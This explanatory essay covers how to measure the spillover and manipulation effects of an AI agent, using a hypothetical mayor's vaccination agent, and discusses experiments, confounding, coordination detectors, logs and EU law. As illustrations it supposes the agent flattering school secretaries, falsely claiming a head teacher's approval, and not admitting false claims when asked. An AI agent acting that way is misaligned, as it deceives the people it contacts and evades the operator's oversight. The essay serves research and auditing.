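Unlike a vaccine, an agent may change during a trial. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop on YouTube, where recommendations change what people want to watch and the algorithm then learns from their new choices. A measurement at one moment can't separate the change in viewers from the change in the algorithm. Similarly, if an agent learns in week 3 that flattery works on school secretaries, the treatment in week 8 is different from the one the trial began with, and the trial's average result may not describe either.

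The agent's learning can also undermine the comparison between towns. If one agent works in 20 towns and remembers what succeeds, what it learns in one town changes how it behaves in the other 19. The towns then affect one another through the agent, even if their residents have never met, so the number of independent observations could be much closer to 1 than to 20.

Giving each town its own copy of the agent, with no shared memory, would prevent this. Each copy could still adapt to its own town, so the trial would measure the effect of an adapting agent. The results would apply only to that model and those instructions, because all the copies would start out behaving the same way. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests repeating the two stages of a saturation design over time to see how spillovers change. This could show whether an agent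 was becoming more harmful as it learned.

The agent should also not know whom the researchers will survey, because an agent scored on the survey could treat those residents better than everyone else. A separate team should collect the data, as one did in the Honduran trial.

### What to measure

None of these designs can detect an effect on something that researchers don't measure. The harmful programmes described earlier often looked successful, or at least harmless, on their main outcome. A trial of the mayor's agent should therefore record more than vaccinations:

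- Untreated people. Survey a random sample of residents the agent never contacted. Ask what they have heard about the vaccine and from whom, as well as whether they have had it.
- Intermediaries' beliefs. Ask the school secretary who approved the notice and compare her answer with the facts. After the trial, show her everything the agent did to influence her and ask whether she objects. Her answer is direct evidence on whether the agent manipulated her.
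- Intermediaries' workload. Count the messages they receive and the hours they spend dealing with them. An agent that sends polite, accurate requests to the same secretary every day can still make her job harder.
- Ties gained and lost. Ask residents who they talk to, both before and after the trial.
- Harm to subgroups. Decide in advance which groups might lose, such as people whose friends oppose the vaccine, and report their results separately.
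- Late effects. Survey everyone again several months after the agent has stopped.

Measuring ties also helps keep the rest of the analysis valid, because a programme may change the network, as the microfinance evidence suggests. *Quasi-randomization tests for network interference* (2024) assumes that treatment doesn't change who interacts with whom, and Athey and colleagues also treat the network as fixed. Researchers should therefore use the map from before the trial to decide who was exposed, and treat any change in ties as an outcome of the trial.

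Studying a subgroup reduces precision only moderately. If a fifth of residents belong to a vulnerable group, a survey of 100 people in each of 40 towns reaches about 20 of them per town. Under the same formula and correlation, the standard error rises from 0.080 to 0.110 standard deviations. The increase is limited because precision still depends mostly on the number of towns.

Switching the agent off cannot replace a late survey, because the agent's effects may persist. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine taking a language app away from long-time users for a week. The users would lose little fluency, but that would not show that the app had taught them little. Similarly, neighbours who stopped talking to each other after the agent arrived might not start again when it leaves.

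### Matching designs to effects

The table covers the three effects beyond the agent's goal. The last two columns assume that researchers ask people what they have heard and check what intermediaries believe.

| Design | Spillovers | Unintended diffusion | Manipulation of intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | No | No, because untreated people may have heard the message too | Only if a lottery decides which intermediaries the agent contacts |
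| Whole towns | Only as part of the total, unless some residents are off limits | Yes, within towns | Yes, by comparing towns with and without the agent |
| Saturation design | Yes, at each share treated | Yes, including how it changes with the share treated | Yes, including how it changes with the share treated |
| Graph clusters | Only as part of the total | Partly, because messages cross clusters | Partly, because one intermediary may serve several clusters |
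| Exposure mapping | Yes, if the categories are right | Along mapped ties | False beliefs passed along mapped ties |
| Randomisation test | Whether they exist, but not their size | Whether a message travels beyond a given number of ties | Whether false beliefs spread to untreated people |
| Individuals and clusters side by side | Whether they exist and in which direction | Whether untreated people hear the message | Weak evidence at best |
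| Peer encouragement | The effect of one adopting contact | Yes, with traceable codes | No, and manipulation can bias the estimate |
| Reweighted seeding data | Which choice of seeds does more for non-seeds | Which choice spreads a message further | Which choice leaves more false beliefs |
| Causal message passing | Only as part of the total | Only as a change in the overall share who have heard | No |

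## What can be detected when nobody ran an experiment?

Most operators will launch their agents without a randomized experiment. Suppose the mayor's office switches its agent on, and three months later the records show that residents with vaccinated friends are much more likely to be vaccinated. The agent may have set off a cascade, but the same pattern could appear if it had influenced nobody.

### Why friends resemble each other

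Friends may behave alike because one influenced the other, because similar people become friends (homophily), or because they share the same surroundings. A client who gets the vaccine after talking to the hairdresser may have been persuaded, but the two may also have met in a running club whose members all look after their health, or both may have seen the same poster. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of Ian, who follows Joey off a bridge. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends through a shared love of thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Holding Joey back would stop Ian only in the first case.

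Similarity between friends alone can produce a large gap. Suppose half the residents are health-conscious and have an 80 per cent chance of getting the vaccine, while the rest have a 20 per cent chance. Nobody influences anyone, but 90 per cent of friendships are between people of the same type. A resident with a vaccinated friend then has a 64 per cent chance of being vaccinated, compared with 36 per cent if the friend is unvaccinated.

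Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers generally can't separate influence from hidden similarity using only data on friendships and behaviour. Friends tend to share hidden traits that affect what they do, so a friend's behaviour can predict a person's behaviour even if neither influences the other. Observing people for longer doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have to measure the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendships, or make strong assumptions.

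In their 2007 study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tried another way to distinguish influence from shared surroundings. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat, influence should run mainly from Lee to Pat, whereas shared surroundings should affect both. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this kind of asymmetry, which can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

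Groups pose a similar problem. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a widely cited 1993 article, analysed models in which people respond to the average behaviour of their group. In a simple version for the town, a resident's expected chance of vaccination, measured from a common baseline, is

$$y = \beta \bar{y} + \gamma z$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the neighbourhood average, $z$ is 1 if the neighbourhood has a clinic and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of social influence and of the clinic. Everyone in a neighbourhood has the same $z$, so averaging both sides gives

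$$\bar{y} = \frac{\gamma z}{1-\beta}$$

If vaccination is 20 percentage points higher where there is a clinic, the clinic may have added all 20 points without any social influence ($\beta = 0$). Or it may have added 10, which social influence then doubled ($\beta = 0.5$). The records fit both explanations equally well. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this "reflection problem" to watching a person and their mirror image move together without understanding how mirrors work.

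### How much of the apparent contagion survives matching?

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how much similarity between contacts can be mistaken for influence. They studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger in the months after Yahoo launched a mobile service called Go. The share of contacts who had adopted Go was five times as high for adopters as for other users.

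The researchers compared each user who had an adopting friend with a user who had none. When they picked the second user at random, people with an adopting friend appeared nine times as likely to adopt in the first two-week comparison. They then matched users by how likely they had been to have an adopting friend, based on 46 characteristics such as location, device and the kinds of pages they read, and the ratio fell to about three. For people with four or more adopting friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one.

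Influence could explain at most 49.8 per cent of adoption among people whose friends had adopted. The true share may be lower because matching can't account for similarities between friends that the 46 characteristics missed, or for an advertisement that both friends saw.

Matching also changed the apparent shape of the contagion. In the random comparison, each extra adopting friend seemed to matter more than the last, as in a complex contagion, but after matching, each extra friend mattered about the same or less. The first pattern arose because larger groups of adopting friends were also more alike. An operator who saw the first pattern in an agent's records could wrongly conclude that residents needed several friends to persuade them. The phone-coupon trial avoided this error by randomly encouraging people's friends.

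Researchers can also ask how strong a hidden similarity would have to be to explain a result away. In *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, Clark (2026) divides the observed ratio by a "bias factor", which increases with how strongly a hidden trait could distort the comparison. If the quotient is still above 1, some influence remains.

Clark applies this to the US bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill, then passed an amended version four days later after 58 members switched from no to yes. Among members who first voted no, a working tie to a yes voter was associated with a 27.3 per cent chance of switching, compared with 23.7 per cent for a tie to a no voter, after adjusting for party. The ratio is 1.15, with a lower confidence limit of 1.04, so a bias factor above 1.04 would remove the evidence of influence. The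 evidence would remain if a hidden trait were a quarter as strong as party, but not if it were half as strong.

### How detectors find coordinated accounts

Outsiders may be able to detect an attempt at influence even if they can't measure its effect. Coordination detectors look for accounts whose timing, content or links are more alike than would be plausible for independent users. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that links accounts sharing traces such as images, hashtag sequences or reposts, then looks for groups among them.

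It is difficult to decide how much similarity is suspicious, because two very active accounts will share many popular hashtags by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each pair of accounts with simulated accounts that are equally active but pick items at random according to their popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs both scored about 0.74 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer than 1 per cent of the random comparisons were as similar for the less active pair, compared with over 90 per cent for the more active pair.

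Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. On average, the best version ranked an operation's account above an ordinary one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation but worse than guessing for one Iranian operation. The test covered only accounts with enough activity to compare.

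A tight cluster of similar accounts is weak evidence of coordination by itself. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) found that search methods returned significantly dense groups even when they had failed to find the real operation. Whether anyone can find an operation depends on its size, how strongly its members' behaviour stands out and the size of the population. When four independent and equally informative kinds of evidence are combined, the signal in each needs to be only half as strong as it would with one kind alone.

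The result also depends on the baseline, meaning how much similar behavior is expected without coordination. Two residents may share the clinic's post within minutes of each other because they are both online at lunchtime, or because the post has just appeared. A baseline that ignores either reason will make them look coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues cite a study in which adding ordinary accounts for comparison removed the statistical evidence that different states had coordinated their operations.

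### When a genuine campaign looks fake

Real grassroots campaigns coordinate too. If 50 parents agree to post about a school closure at eight o'clock, a detector may correctly find that they aren't acting independently. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes coordination from inauthenticity and from harm, and notes that researchers have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. People can also act alike without any plan, as when a meme spreads. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns without direct human control. Coordination among agents therefore doesn't prove that someone ordered it.

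Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured these errors by adding fictional campaigns, written by a language model, to real data from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors based on surface overlap were often unreliable. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, detected many campaigns almost perfectly but others poorly.

In one of the hardest cases, setting that detector to catch 80 per cent of campaign channels also made it flag 16.6 per cent of genuine ones. Given ten campaign channels and 195 genuine ones, it would catch eight and wrongly flag about 32, so four in five flagged channels would be genuine. It wrongly flagged 30 per cent of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small. Channels that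 repeat the same news sources were especially likely to look coordinated.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation of Telegram populated by AI agents, and every detector failed there. The simulated channels were already about 40 times as alike as the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues had recommended testing detectors in simulations, but this result suggests that such tests can mislead unless the simulated users are as varied as real people. Detection on real platforms could also become harder as more people write with AI. In the simulation, detectors sometimes flagged channels that the campaign had persuaded but did not run. By analogy, a hairdresser who sincerely repeats an agent's claims could look like one of the agent's accounts.

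Published accuracy figures for bot detectors may be too optimistic. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests often inflate performance and that detectors often fail as automated personas change. It recommends testing detectors on later data and on very active but innocent users. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously under public audit, partly to prevent misuse.

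### What the operator's logs can show

None of these detectors would detect the mayor's agent, because it sends private emails from a single address. The mayor's office can see much more, because its logs can record whom the agent contacted, when, under what identity, what it said and what they replied.

With those records, the office could check the claim that the head teacher had approved the notice. Asking the head teacher would reveal the deception without any need to estimate an effect. The e-mail system, rather than the agent, should produce the log, because agents don't always admit to false claims when asked. But a log can't show what the secretary would have done otherwise, or what the hairdresser said to her clients afterwards.

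Researchers could also use logs to estimate the agent's effect, though this is an inference from the methods above. They would look for residents who seemed equally suitable as seeds, only some of whom the agent chose, and compare outcomes between the friends of those it chose and the friends of those it didn't. This assumes that the logs record everything the agent knew when it chose, that such residents exist, and that the reason it chose one over another was unrelated to the outcome.

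Time stamps can also help. According to *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025), the order in which people permanently adopt something can separate their influence on one another from shared causes, if there is no other confounding. That condition is hard to meet. In the Yahoo data, among friends who adopted on the same day, similarity made influence look about three times as large as it was.

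Researchers can survey intermediaries to learn about conversations that were not logged. They can ask the hairdresser what she repeated and to whom, then compare her answer with the agent's message. This assumes that people remember accurately, answer honestly and know what influenced them.

When some people don't reply to a survey, Manski recommends first working out what the replies show without assuming anything about the missing answers. Suppose the office surveys 40 intermediaries, 30 reply and 6 of those had been misled. If none of the missing 10 was misled, the share is 6 out of 40, or 15 per cent. If all of them were, it is 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. The true figure must lie between the two if the replies are accurate. Reporting 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent, would assume that the missing people were misled at the same rate as those who replied.

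### Staggered launches and held-out regions

An operator that launches in some towns before others creates a comparison. Suppose vaccination rises from 60 to 68 per cent in the early towns and from 61 to 64 per cent over the same months in towns still waiting for the agent. The estimated effect is

$$(68-60)-(64-61) = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption would be wrong if the operator had started in towns where a new clinic was about to open. It also assumes that the agent doesn't affect the waiting towns. If one of their three points came from people in the early towns spreading the news, the true effect in the early towns would be 6 points.

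Researchers have used Facebook's gradual arrival on college campuses in this way to study mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that such studies need extra care when the order of launch wasn't random.

Once every town has the agent, a staggered launch no longer provides a comparison. Permanently withholding the agent from some regions preserves a comparison and can reveal slow effects, such as lost friendships. This design relies on the same assumptions as a staggered launch, but they become harder to defend over time as people move, talk across borders and face different local events. Choosing the withheld regions by lottery would turn the launch into an experiment.

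Each method can fail for a different reason, so if logs, surveys and a staggered launch all point to a spillover of similar size, a single mistaken assumption is less likely to explain the result.

### What even randomised trials miss

An experiment would remove many of these problems, but not all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2025 that trials randomising individual social media users can't establish how a platform affects society. Outcomes such as polarisation arise between people, so adding up short-term effects on individuals may miss them.

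Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that small effects in trials on social media users do not rule out large effects on society. Their main examples are experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. Some participants switched to a chronological feed, but their friends kept the usual algorithm, so the participants still saw posts that the algorithm had first shown to their friends. Other participants stopped using the platform for six weeks, which may be too short to undo years of influence.

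A later experiment on X supports their point about history. Turning on the platform's algorithm affected people who had been using a chronological feed, but turning it off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it. A trial that only turned the algorithm off would have suggested that it made no difference.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from how such systems work that these problems will usually make effects look too small. But the bias can run the other way, as in the earlier quiz example, where an ordinary A/B test showed a gain when the total effect was a loss. They still support trials, but want longer ones that randomise whole communities, combined with observation and theory, as in climate science and public health.

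The same reasoning suggests that even a 40-town trial could miss some effects of AI agents. If agents across the country began writing to school secretaries, secretaries might stop trusting unexpected e-mails from anyone. That change would also reach the trial towns without an agent, so comparing them with the towns that had one would not reveal it.

### Two European laws

Measured effects can also matter legally. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

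The Act applies to systems that have either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the operator intended the distortion or, under the recitals, that anyone intended the harm. But the regulator does need evidence of what people would have done without the agent. A comparison between towns can provide that evidence for a group, but an average can't prove that the agent changed any one person's decision.

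The false claim about the head teacher shows how much the ban leaves out. It is deceptive and may change the secretary's decision, but significant harm would be hard to show. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if a campaign frightened people out of necessary medical treatment. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is generally €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

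Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act helps outside researchers get data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study "systemic risks", including harm to elections, civic debate and public health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public.

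Detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the required access to public data.

Article 40 could help researchers follow an agent's claims across a large platform and check whether accounts that look coordinated are genuine. It would not give them the mayor's e-mails, or the agent's logs unless a designated platform or search engine held them. If a campaign runs through private messages, the operator may therefore hold the best evidence.
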